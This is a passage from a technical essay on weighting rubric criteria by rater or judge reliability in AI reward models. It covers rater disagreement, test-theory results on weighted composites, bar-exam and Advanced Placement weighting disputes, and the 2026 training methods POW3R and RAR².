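Adding judges helped only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues held out one of three people at a time and compared that person, and the judges, with the average of the other two. For natural language, the correlation rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for the average of five, while the held-out person reached 0.43. (The paper reports angles, and these correlations are their cosines.) The researchers extrapolated that an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 0.40. On task quality, five judges reached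 0.63 and the held-out person 0.55.

A few hand-picked examples suggest what the judges miss. One user asked how to file a complaint against a local health centre that demanded money from patients. The judges valued detailed instructions, while people also cared whether the answer recognised that the user depended on the centre and might fear retaliation. By contrast, when a user asked which documents are needed to open a bank account, all five judges and all three people gave full marks for task quality.

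The evidence for the contrast is limited because task quality is the study's only objective criterion. The gap between judges and people also varied greatly by language and almost vanished in Telugu.

### Careless raters and ambiguous criteria

Treating all disagreement as error is also a mistake. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation a sentence expresses between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They concluded from the answers that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it can reveal a vague sentence, an unclear category or a careless worker. Whether a lower weight makes sense depends on the cause of the disagreement.

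Carelessness comes closest to the random error that reliability weighting assumes. Suppose a fifth of raters click at random on a yes-or-no criterion. An answer that careful raters pass 90% of the time then has a true score of 0.82, and one they pass 10% of the time has a true score of 0.18. The answers stay in the right order, so the true score still reflects the quality the criterion is meant to measure. Lowering the criterion's weight is a reasonable response to the extra noise, but removing the careless raters is better because the careful judgments keep their full weight.

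To find careless workers, Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody looks careless just for getting a difficult batch. They then look for people who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. A minority whose members agree with each other therefore passes the check. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers.

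An ambiguous criterion makes even careful raters disagree. The penalty for irrelevant sources in EvidenceAgentBench is probably an example, since the two judges apparently read it differently. When raters read the wording in two ways, the true score mixes two criteria in proportions that depend on how many raters choose each reading. A lower weight can limit the damage until the developer rewrites the criterion, but the policy still learns from a mixture that nobody intended.

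Aroyo and Welty found that making annotation guidelines more and more precise removed disagreement without improving quality, because it forced annotators to make choices they might not think valid. For example, an official guideline required annotators to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital when the sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Annotators who follow this rule will all agree on a label that is probably wrong.

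Experts may also be unable to put their standards into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert, starting with information about the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's written criteria improved the model's accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and reduced it for the other seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. The experts may have relied on judgment they could not articulate, but they wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, and the editing method may be bad at using such descriptions.

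Aroyo and Welty defend disagreement, but they still give unclear sentences less weight when they train and test a system. They reason that a sentence that people find hard to classify should not serve as a strong example for a machine. Unlike reliability weighting, this leaves clear examples at full weight.

### Missing facts

Raters can disagree because a conversation leaves out something they need to know. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% of cases with genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Preference data for general-purpose models seem to have a similar problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute most disagreements between raters to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, rather than simple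 noise.

Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen, which is often unsuitable for people with kidney disease, and the user has not mentioned their kidneys. If 70% of raters assume the user's kidneys are healthy and pass the answer, its true score is 0.7. This score depends on the raters' assumptions as much as on the advice.

Lowering the weight of "advice is sound" for every prompt would be a poor solution. It could weaken the incentive to ask about kidney disease, which may be the most useful thing the policy can learn from this prompt. The developer could instead add the missing fact or reward answers that ask for it.

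### Differences in expertise and values

When raters differ in expertise, the true score can be wrong. If only 20% of raters know that two drugs interact dangerously, an answer that recommends taking them together may have a true score of 0.8, and more ratings from the same pool won't correct it. Lowering the criterion's weight would reduce the influence of the few raters who noticed the danger. Giving those raters more weight or recruiting others like them makes more sense.

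However, who counts as an expert depends on the question. In Aroyo and Welty's test, the medical experts were no more accurate overall than the crowd (0.79 against 0.81). The experts were more likely than the crowd to mark a relation they knew to be true even though the sentence did not express it.

When raters' values differ, there may be no correct answer for their average to approach. Suppose raters judge whether advice about a colleague who drinks at work is ethically sound. Sixty percent pass answers that recommend telling the employer and fail answers that recommend talking to the colleague first. The other 40% do the opposite, and every rater would give the same verdicts if asked again. The two kinds of answer therefore have true scores of 0.6 and 0.4. No rater holds the view these averages describe, since each thinks one kind is right and the other wrong. If both kinds are equally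 common, the reliability of one rater's verdict is only 0.04 (a true variance of 0.01 out of a total variance of 0.25).

At full weight, the policy learns the majority's view from the criterion, because training favours whichever answer scores higher. Multiplying the weight by the reliability reduces the weight to 4% of its full value, so clarity, format or some other criterion will probably determine which side of the moral dispute the policy's advice takes.

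*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) raises a related objection to majority voting. It cites evidence that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech, a difference that is lost when the majority decides the label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data-labelling research, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, White, male perspective.

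To preserve such differences, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict the individual verdicts of 18 raters on whether social media posts contained hate speech. The majority vote among its predictions matched the raters' majority verdict somewhat better than a model trained only on majority labels did. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 59.5 compared with 57.3. This suggests that the raters' disagreements follow a pattern, although the gain might also come simply from training on every vote instead of only the majority label. On six emotion-labelling tasks, the model with individual predictions did better on two, or on four when the researchers excluded raters who had labelled few posts.

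Lin and colleagues likewise argue that experts can reasonably apply different standards. Their models matched an expert's exact score 33 to 36% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4 to 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. They attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgments that the harder dimensions require. But market size seems to require outside knowledge too, and they initially list it among the subjective dimensions.

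An accuracy of 4% is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so the model probably erred in a consistent direction, such as always scoring too high. The low accuracy shows that the model failed to learn the experts' standards, but it is weak evidence about how much the experts disagreed or why.

### How far reliability limits validity

Defenders of reliability weighting can reply that a policy cannot learn a standard that nobody can apply the same way twice. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that experts struggle to do this. When experts scored proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 25.0% had fallen by a point and 37.5% had risen by a point. The paper does not give the number of scores, which could be as few as eight given these percentages. No score moved by more than one point, so the experts were not just guessing.

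Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind educational and psychological tests, makes the reply precise. If the random errors in a score are unrelated to some outside measure, then

correlation of the score with the measure = correlation of the true score with the measure × √reliability

Random error lowers the correlation between scores and another measure because it adds variation unrelated to that measure. Since no correlation can be greater than 1, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. The limit is about 0.95 for a reliability of 0.9 and 0.63 for a reliability of 0.4.

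The bound is a good reason to discard scores from raters who contradict themselves so often that reliability is close to zero, since such scores can hardly reflect soundness or any other quality. But a high ceiling does not guarantee a high correlation, so the bound is not a reason to prefer the more reliable of two scores. The essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit had a ceiling of about 0.89 or higher but correlated with the human scores at 0.56 at most. In the invented cases at the start of this section, a single physician's score correlates with soundness at 0.60 (0.95 × √0.4), while a length-based score correlates with it at 0.28 (0.30 × √0.9).

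The bound also applies only to single scores, but a policy learns from thousands of them. Independent errors partly cancel out over many updates, so a policy can learn a standard that raters apply only roughly, though it will need more data.

Whether the bound applies depends on what the reliability coefficient counts as error. In the dispute about the colleague, a reliability of 0.04 gives a ceiling of 0.2, yet each verdict would correlate perfectly with the same rater's verdict a week later. The coefficient counts differences in raters' values as error, but a rater's values affect both of their verdicts, so the errors are not independent. The bound only limits how well one rater's verdict can predict things that do not depend on who the rater is. The dispute is therefore not a case of a standard that nobody can apply consistently, because each person consistently applies a different one.

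Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes another case where the bound seems to fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. A common coefficient, based on how strongly the ten verdicts correlate with one another, put the reliability of the totals at 0.52, which would limit their correlation with the correct totals to 0.72. The actual correlation was 0.92. The coefficient counts differences that come from the choice of ten points as error, but the correct totals use the same ten points and so share those differences.

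Even the correct verdicts had a coefficient of 0.52. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers differed. To measure a judge's noise on one criterion, a developer needs repeated judgments on that criterion, not a measure of how well different criteria go together.

The formula can also be reversed to estimate how much of a low correlation is due to noise. For the data from Mukherjee and colleagues, this means dividing the judge–person correlation by the square roots of the judge–judge and person–person correlations, which serve as the two reliabilities. The results are 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for natural language. If random error were the only problem, all three would be close to 1. So on the subjective criteria, even the average of infinitely many judges would differ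 considerably from the average of infinitely many people.

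## What test theory says about weighting by reliability

The square-root limit applies to a single score, but a reward adds up several. Examination boards face the same problem when they add an essay mark to a multiple-choice mark, and psychometricians have studied how to weight such sums since at least the early 1940s. Their answers differ because some wanted a total that would stay the same if the test were repeated, while others wanted the total that best measures what the examiner wants to know.

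### Making the total as consistent as possible

The standard formula for the reliability of a weighted sum appears in a review for Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, by Qingping He (2009), *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*. If the errors on different components are unrelated, it amounts to

reliability of the composite = 1 − (w₁²e₁ + w₂²e₂ + … + wₖ²eₖ) / V

where w is a component's weight, e its error variance, and V the variance of the whole composite. Correlations between the components enter through V, which related true scores make larger without adding any error.

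In the running example, suppose first that the true scores for format and advice are uncorrelated. With the importance weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the true variance of the composite is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The error variance is 0.3² × 0.11 + 0.7² × 1.5 = 0.745, about 99% of it from the advice scores. The composite's reliability is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.745), or 0.44.

Mosier (1943), in *On the reliability of a weighted composite*, derived the weights that maximize a composite's reliability. A component's weight rises with its correlations with the other components and falls with its error variance, regardless of the component's importance. When format and advice are uncorrelated, the maximum reliability is 0.90, reached by putting all the weight on format. Even if their true scores correlate at 0.5, the most reliable composite has 96% of its weight on format and 4% on advice.

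Comparing 0.44 with 0.90 is misleading because changing the weights also changes what the composite measures. The 0.44 is for a noisy measure of mostly sound advice, and the 0.90 is for a precise measure of formatting. Lord and Woodbury (1955), in *The Most Reliable Composite Score*, avoided this problem by fixing the composite's true score in advance. They then asked how to divide a given amount of testing time among several tests and weight the scores. They found that the absolute value of a test's best weight depends only on the test's standard error of measurement (the square root of its error variance) for one unit of time.

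Importance still affects how time is allocated. The best share of time for a test is proportional to its importance multiplied by its standard error. A noisy but important test therefore gets many more questions, and its lower weight per point only offsets the larger number of points. When each test is scored by its average per question instead of its total, its weight is exactly its importance.

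In the running example, a developer who could collect ten judgments per answer would use about one for format and nine for advice. Averaging the judgments on each criterion and applying the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.93 with the target composite, compared with 0.89 for five judgments each. So once the target is fixed, low reliability is first a reason to measure a criterion more often. Reliability weights are for a developer who can't collect more judgments and has to use the scores available.

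Penev and Raykov (2006), in *On the relationship between maximal reliability and maximal validity of linear composites*, show that the same weights maximize both a composite's reliability and its validity only when its component tests are congeneric. Congeneric tests all measure one underlying quality, though perhaps on different scales and with different amounts of error. The item-response method of Yazdani and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, which a rubric covering both format and medical soundness does not meet.

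### Estimating the target composite

Most developers want to know how good an answer is according to their own priorities, so the correlation with the target composite is the more useful standard. US school districts had the same problem when they began to combine classroom observations, student surveys and test-score gains into one rating for each teacher. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2012) separates the problem into two steps. First, policymakers choose value weights (called importance weights here) based on how much each quality matters. Then statistical methods give the best estimate of each quality from all the available scores, and the estimates are combined using the value weights. The usual practice is instead to apply the value weights directly to the noisy scores.

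If true scores and errors are both uncorrelated across criteria, a format score contains no information about advice. The best linear estimate of each true score is then the observed score shrunk towards its mean, as described earlier. Multiplying each estimate by its criterion's importance and adding the results gives each observed score a weight of importance times reliability. In this case, the simplest version of reliability weighting is the correct answer to the estimation problem.

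These are the results for the running example. The last column gives the share of answer pairs that the composite would put in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed scores:

| Weights | Format | Advice | Reliability of the composite | Correlation with the target | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Importance × reliability | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 26% |
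| Importance ÷ error variance | 2.70 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Format only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 38% |

Reliability rises with each row of the table, but the correlation with the target is highest in the second row. The improvement there is small, about one pair in a hundred, even though the two reliabilities differ greatly. Dividing the importance weights by the error variance does worse than leaving them unchanged.

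The last row shows what a reliability gate with a cutoff of 0.5 would produce. It has by far the worst correlation, because the gate removes the criterion that makes up most of the target. Removing a minor criterion lowers the correlation much less. If the importance weights were reversed, with 0.7 for format and 0.3 for advice, the correlation with the target would be 0.87 whether or not the gate removed advice.

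Developers also have to estimate the reliabilities, and underestimating one does more harm than overestimating it. If they estimated the reliability of the advice scores at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the resulting weights would still give a correlation of 0.68. If they estimated it at 0.2, the correlation would fall to 0.65, slightly below the correlation with plain importance weights. Underestimates are easy to make when few answers in the sample fail the criterion.

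Some training methods already divide each component by its own spread, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed. Noise increases the spread, so this division lowers the weight of a noisy criterion. In the example, it raises the correlation from 0.66 to 0.68, most of the possible gain, without requiring a measure of reliability. When the true scores have equal variances, as they do here, the best further adjustment is to multiply each component by the square root of its reliability. Multiplying by the full reliability would correct for the same noise twice and make the correlation slightly lower than with no further adjustment.

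### Criteria that go together

Good answers are often good in several ways at once. If answers that follow the format also tend to contain sound advice, the format score is some evidence about the advice, and the best weights should make use of it. For two criteria with the same true variance and unrelated errors, the formulas of Mihaly and colleagues for estimating the first true score are

weight on the first score = r₁(1 − r₂ρ²) / (1 − r₁r₂ρ²)

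weight on the second score = (1 − r₁)r₂ρ / (1 − r₁r₂ρ²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities and ρ is the correlation between the true scores. When ρ is zero, the second weight disappears and the first is simply r₁. The second weight also disappears if the first score is perfectly reliable, since there is then nothing left to learn from elsewhere.

With a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate of the true advice score is 0.34 times the advice score plus 0.30 times the format score (both measured from their means). The best estimate of the true format score is 0.89 times the format score plus 0.02 times the advice score, so the advice score adds very little to it. Weighting the advice estimate by 0.7 and the format estimate by 0.3 gives final weights of 0.47 for the format score and 0.25 for the advice score. More than two-fifths of the weight on the format score comes from its use in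 predicting the true advice score.

The more closely the two are related, the further the best weights move from the importance weights:

| Correlation of true scores | Best weight, format | Best weight, advice | Correlation with target, importance weights | Correlation with target, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

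When the two criteria correlate at 0.5, the composite would put 20% of pairs in the wrong order with the best weights and 25% with the importance weights, so using the best weights helps much more than it did for unrelated criteria. Multiplying importance by reliability is no longer optimal, but it gives a correlation of 0.78 and captures about 70% of the gain. In the bottom row, the two criteria are congeneric, so the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances and don't depend on the importance the developer assigned.

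With these weights, a developer who cares mostly about sound advice ends up with a composite that consists mostly of formatting. This is a sensible way to estimate quality, just as a doctor might rely more on a precise blood test than on a patient's vague account of the symptoms they want relieved. But it depends on the correlation between formatting and sound advice staying the same. Mihaly and colleagues warn that their analysis assumes a low-stakes setting, and that assumption fails when training pushes a policy towards higher scores.

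The errors also need to be uncorrelated. If a judge likes an answer's tone and scores it higher on everything, the scores will correlate more strongly than the qualities do, and the formulas will give format too much weight as a proxy for advice. The general version of the method can handle correlated errors, but someone has to measure them. Bias is a harder problem. Mihaly and colleagues assume that each score is an unbiased measure of its quality, so the raters who mistook length for soundness in the earlier example would break the method, and no one could detect this from the reliabilities.

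A developer could get the weights without these formulas. Mihaly and colleagues suggest measuring everything twice and running a regression that predicts each second measurement from all the first ones, with the coefficients serving as the statistical weights. For a rubric, this would mean having a second set of raters score the same answers independently, not running the same AI judge twice.

### Extra weight helps up to a point

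Kane and Case (2004) give the general result for two tests in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*. For cases where no outside measure is available, they define validity as the correlation between the observed composite and a target composite with weights chosen in advance. Giving extra weight to the more reliable test tends to make the composite more reliable and, up to a point, more valid, but beyond that point validity falls. They add that choosing the weights to maximise reliability is "generally not a good strategy" if an examiner has designed the two tests to measure distinct skills.

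The bar examination, which American lawyers must pass to practise, shows where the turning point can lie. Most states combine a long multiple-choice test, the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), with essays and practical tasks. Susan Case, who was director of testing at the body that produces the MBE, applied the model to it in *Best Practices with Weighting Examination Components*, a 2008 column for The Bar Examiner. She put the reliability of the MBE at 0.90, that of the written part at 0.72, and the correlation between the two at 0.60. These three figures are enough to calculate the whole trade-off, if all scores are on a common scale and the target gives its weights to true scores with equal variances:

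| Weight on the MBE | Reliability of the total | Correlation with the target, both parts equally important | Correlation with the target, written part twice as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 33% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Suppose an examiner thinks the written part is twice as important as the MBE, so the MBE's importance weight is 33%. Raising the weight to 50% improves the correlation with the target from 0.91 to 0.93. Raising it to 80%, the weight that gives the highest reliability, lowers the correlation to 0.89, which is worse than leaving it at 33%. The best weight for the MBE is about 51% in this case and about 61% if the two parts matter equally.

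Case recommends a weight of at least 50% for the MBE, however important one thinks each part is. This is good advice for the two views of importance in the table, but not in general. An examiner who cared only about the skills in the written part would do best with about 32% on the MBE. The recommendation also depends on a large overlap between the two parts, whose scores would have a correlation of about 0.75 if both were free of error.

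The overlap is smaller for the Multistate Performance Test, a written component in which candidates work through practical legal tasks. *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* (Case, 2008) examined nine jurisdictions that used it. With three hours of testing time, the performance test had a reliability of only 0.46, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for essays and 0.81 for the MBE. After correction for unreliability, it correlated with the MBE at 0.58, while the essays correlated at 0.76 to 0.78. Mosier's condition would therefore reduce the performance test's weight both because its scores are noisy and because it measures something the other parts do not, even though the second reason is why an examiner would want to include it.

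The reliability was low because each task takes 90 minutes and only two fit into three hours, not because graders were unable to judge them. Case estimates that six tasks would have a reliability of 0.69, slightly higher than that of six essays. A rubric criterion can likewise seem unreliable merely because a broad quality is measured by a single verdict.

### The dispute over essays and multiple-choice questions

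Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether examiners should give more weight to multiple-choice questions because they are more reliable. Wainer and Thissen (1993) support doing so in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*. They argue that an examiner should weight each section "by its value to the measurement goals of the test" (quoted in Childs, Elgie and colleagues, 2004, *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*). Most testing programmes instead weight sections by the time they take, which typically yields a less reliable total than the best weights would.

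The argument is strongest if essays and multiple-choice questions measure the same thing. The same group of researchers examined this in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993), using Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. They found evidence that the free-response sections in computer science and chemistry mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections.

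Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) found, in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, that written answers in chemistry and United States history yielded little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections provided. Students could choose which of the written questions to answer, and scoring them on their choice alone gave almost as much information as scoring what they wrote. An examiner interested only in prediction could therefore score the choices without reading the answers, but this might stop working once students learned which questions to choose.

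Later work has not settled the matter. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016) studied ten Advanced Placement exams in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* and still described the underlying structure of mixed-format tests as equivocal. The answer may also depend on the kind of written task, since the bar exam figures show essays overlapping with multiple-choice questions much more than practical tasks do.

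In 2001, Lawrence Rudner argued against relying on reliability. According to Childs and colleagues, he worried that focusing on reliability would make researchers lose sight of validity, and he described a test whose multiple-choice section was more reliable than its written section but less closely related to an outside measure. Qingping He reports that Rudner also found that a composite can become more valid while becoming less reliable, provided its two parts are not highly correlated.

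Suppose a multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.9 and correlates at 0.4 with later performance at work, while an essay section has a reliability of 0.7 and correlates at 0.5 with that performance. The sections' scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.5 with each other. If the examiner cuts the weight on multiple choice from 80% to 40%, the reliability of the total falls from 0.91 to 0.84, but its correlation with performance rises from 0.46 to 0.53. This pattern is consistent with the traditional view that the square root of reliability limits validity, although He's review contrasts the two. In this example the limit falls from 0.95 to 0.91, and the correlation with performance remains far below it.

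Rudner could be right, and so could Wainer and Thissen, since they have different goals. If the sections measure one proficiency, the more reliable section is better evidence about it, and the examiner loses nothing by relying on it. If the written section measures something else of value, extra weight on multiple choice makes the total score reflect less of that quality and more of what multiple choice measures. Reliability coefficients don't show which is the case. An examiner needs the correlation between the sections' true scores, and also needs to decide what the exam is for.

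Testing programmes have mostly chosen not to weight sections purely to maximise reliability. *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams* (Powers and Brennan, 2009) used samples of 20,000 students for each of two exams, biology and world history. Multiple-choice questions accounted for 60% of the points in biology and 50% in world history. Maximising reliability would have required 80 to 90% in both. The multiple-choice sections had reliabilities of around 0.9, while the written section of the history exam had only 0.58. In both exams, including the written section made the total less reliable than the multiple-choice section alone.

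Powers and Brennan thought test developers were unlikely to reduce the written part below 40%, even though doing so would increase reliability. They also cautioned that only one person scored each written answer. Their data therefore cannot separate disagreement between raters from a student's luck with the questions, and their estimate of the written section's reliability may be inaccurate.

In medical schools, the weights teachers prefer can also differ from those that maximize reliability, though by less. *Differential Weighting for Subcomponent Measures of Integrated Clinical Encounter Scores* (2016) studied two cohorts of about 180 final-year students, who examined actors playing patients and then wrote up their findings in a patient note. Faculty wanted the note to count for 60 to 70% of the combined score, but reliability was highest when it counted for 40 to 50%. That the best weights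 were so nearly equal suggests that the two parts did not differ greatly in reliability, and the faculty's weights may have made the combined score only slightly less reliable.

### When the weights hardly matter

Much of this dispute concerns totals with only two or three parts. When a total has many positively correlated parts, almost any reasonable set of weights produces nearly the same ranking. Wang and Stanley reached this conclusion in a 1970 review of the research, where they wrote that weighting has the most effect when a composite contains "but a few relatively independent variables" (quoted in Childs and colleagues).

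Childs and colleagues saw this in a mathematics test for 14- and 15-year-olds in Ontario. The testing programme's policy was to weight multiple-choice, short-answer and extended questions in the ratio 2:2:6. The researchers compared this with 3:3:4 and 1:1:8 on two versions of the test. The weighted totals correlated with the unweighted ones at 0.97 or more in every case.

The largest test of the idea is *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection* (Benton, 2018), which covers 515 Cambridge Assessment exams, each with at least 5,000 candidates and typically about 30 questions. Benton checked how well the scores predicted the same candidates' results in their other exams. On average, the best predictions came from giving about 30% more weight to one-mark questions and about 30% less to the longest ones. Rescoring the exams this way raised the median correlation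 with other results from 0.777 to 0.778.

Benton also found that a question's correlation with the rest of the exam, a common sign of a good question, had almost no relation to its best weight in a sum. Questions with strong correlations were still good predictors of other results when taken one at a time. A question can correlate with the others because it measures ability accurately, or because it repeats what they have already measured. In a rubric, three criteria that check for the same warning in slightly different words would agree closely. A developer who took this agreement as a sign of quality would increase the weight of a warning that was already counted three times.

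Is a rubric more like a thirty-question exam or a bar exam with two parts? It depends on how many criteria there are and how strongly they correlate. Suppose all criteria are equally important and have the same spread, and half of them have a reliability of 0.9 and the other half 0.4. The following are the correlations between the plain sum and the sum with reliability weights:

| Correlation between any two criteria | 2 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
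|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the criteria are unrelated, adding more of them does not make the weights less important. If two weighted sums are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.93, they disagree about which of two answers is better in about 12% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.99, they disagree in about 5%.

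The criteria in real rubrics seem to correlate rather weakly. For the ten-point science checklists that Zhu analysed, the coefficient of 0.52 implies an average correlation of only about 0.10. Tyagi and colleagues also found that about half the weight was on criteria that every answer in a group passed or every answer failed, so a rubric has fewer active criteria than its length suggests. If five of ten criteria are active and they correlate at 0.10, reliability weights would change the order of about one pair in ten. That effect is much larger than the one Benton found for exams, though most of the reordered pairs would be nearly tied.

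Weights matter more when a reward has only a few components, such as the five ratings in HelpSteer2 or a sum of separate scores for safety, accuracy and style. Developers often include such components because they measure different things, so this is where weighting by reliability and ignoring importance is least likely to be safe. In a long rubric of closely related criteria, weighting by reliability is less risky, but it would also change the reward very little.

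## Training experiments that weight or drop criteria by reliability

The classical results concern estimating quality from existing scores. In training, the policy's answers change with the weights, so a small improvement in the estimates could make a larger or smaller difference to the finished model. Four methods from 2026 adjust each criterion's weight in the reward. The first uses how much the policy's answers differ on the criterion, the second uses both that and the stability of the judge's verdicts, the third uses the spread of the ratings, and the fourth uses how well the criterion's verdicts fit with those on the other criteria.

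### POW3R: weighting by differences between answers

Tyagi and colleagues designed POW3R to shift weight away from criteria that all answers in a group pass or all fail. It does not account for whether the judge would give the same verdicts again, which makes it a useful contrast to methods that measure reliability.

The judge gives each answer one verdict per criterion. For each criterion, POW3R calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts across the group of answers and divides it by the average standard deviation for the criterion's category, such as completeness. A ratio above 1 raises the criterion's weight, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. POW3R limits the size of this adjustment and averages it over time, so a criterion that every answer currently fails keeps some weight and can start to affect training once an answer passes it. Each category's share of the reward stays the same.

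In training, POW3R did better than the other rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. It also put 8 to 12 percentage points less of the weight on criteria that could not affect the policy.

But noise also makes verdicts differ. If a judge effectively tosses a coin on a criterion, the verdicts have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the highest possible for pass-or-fail scores. If the judge makes no errors on another criterion and 15 of 16 answers pass it, the standard deviation is only 0.24. POW3R would shift weight from the second criterion to the first.

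Yazdani and colleagues simulated this problem by flipping some of the verdicts on 30% of the criteria. They compared the credits each method gave to answers with the credits that error-free verdicts would have produced. At a medium noise level on medical prompts, the similarity was 47.7% for fixed importance weights and 44.1% for POW3R. POW3R did worse than fixed weights on all four datasets at every noise level.

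### RAR²: separating real differences from judge noise

*RAR²* adds the missing check by having the judge score each answer several times. In the main experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the judge gave five verdicts on each answer for every criterion. If q is the probability that the judge passes a particular answer, the variance of a single verdict has two parts:

variance of a verdict = variance of q between answers + average of q(1 − q)

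The first part of the variance comes from stable differences between answers, and the second comes from judge noise. With one verdict per answer, we can measure only their sum. With five, we can estimate the noise from how much the verdicts on the same answer disagree, and averaging them divides the noise variance by five.

An invented case with four answers shows how to separate the two parts. The criterion is "advice is sound":

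| Answer | Passes out of 5 | Average verdict | Estimated noise variance of one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The last column is passes times failures, divided by 5 × 4. For answer A, that is 4 × 1 / 20 = 0.20. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. The average noise variance of one verdict is 0.25, so an average of five verdicts has a noise variance of 0.05.
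2. The four average verdicts have a variance of 0.067.
3. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.017 for stable differences between the answers.
4. The reliability of the average verdict is 0.017 / 0.067 = 0.25.

Noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the answers' pass rates, even though the rates range from 20 to 80%. If the judge had passed the four answers 5, 4, 1 and 0 times, the reliability would have been 0.91.

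This simple estimate is imprecise for small groups and often comes out as zero even when the answers differ. RAR² therefore uses a Beta–Binomial model, which treats the verdicts on an answer as tosses of a biased coin and assumes that these biases follow a beta distribution across answers, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It calculates how well many combinations of average pass rate and reliability explain the observed counts. It also uses a prior that favours low reliability, so a criterion gets a high reliability estimate only when the evidence is clear.

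The result is the probability that the average verdict has a reliability of at least 0.5. If this probability is below 0.55, the gate removes the criterion from the reward for that group of answers.

This standard is lenient, because an average of five verdicts has a reliability of 0.5 even when a single verdict has a reliability of only one sixth. In the running example, a single advice score has a reliability of 0.4, and an average of five would have a reliability of 0.77. RAR² would probably keep the criterion, whereas a gate that required 0.5 from a single score would remove it. RAR² also doesn't penalise a criterion for being rarely failed. If one answer out of 16 breaks a safety rule and the judge catches it all five times, there is no noise and the simple estimate of reliability is 1.

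The gate always keeps the criteria rated most important, those with a weight of at least 8 in absolute value. It also keeps every criterion when fewer than three answers have complete verdicts, or when it would otherwise remove all the positively weighted criteria.

### How much the gate helped

The main comparison is with the fixed weighted sum of Gunjal and colleagues. It averaged the same five verdicts, so RAR²'s advantage does not come from extra judging. The tests were HealthBench, PRBench and a set of professional tasks with a global and a Chinese part. These are the scores in percent for the smaller of two policies, which has 4 billion parameters:

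| Method | HealthBench | PRBench, regular | PRBench, hard | Professional, global | Professional, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| POW3R | 47.7 | 41.9 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 26.4 |
| RAR² (threshold 0.55) | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| RAR² with threshold 0.40 | 46.7 | 40.1 | 18.9 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| RAR² with threshold 0.70 | 44.6 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
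| Gate using the simple estimate | 48.7 | 42.6 | 20.4 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Random removal | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |

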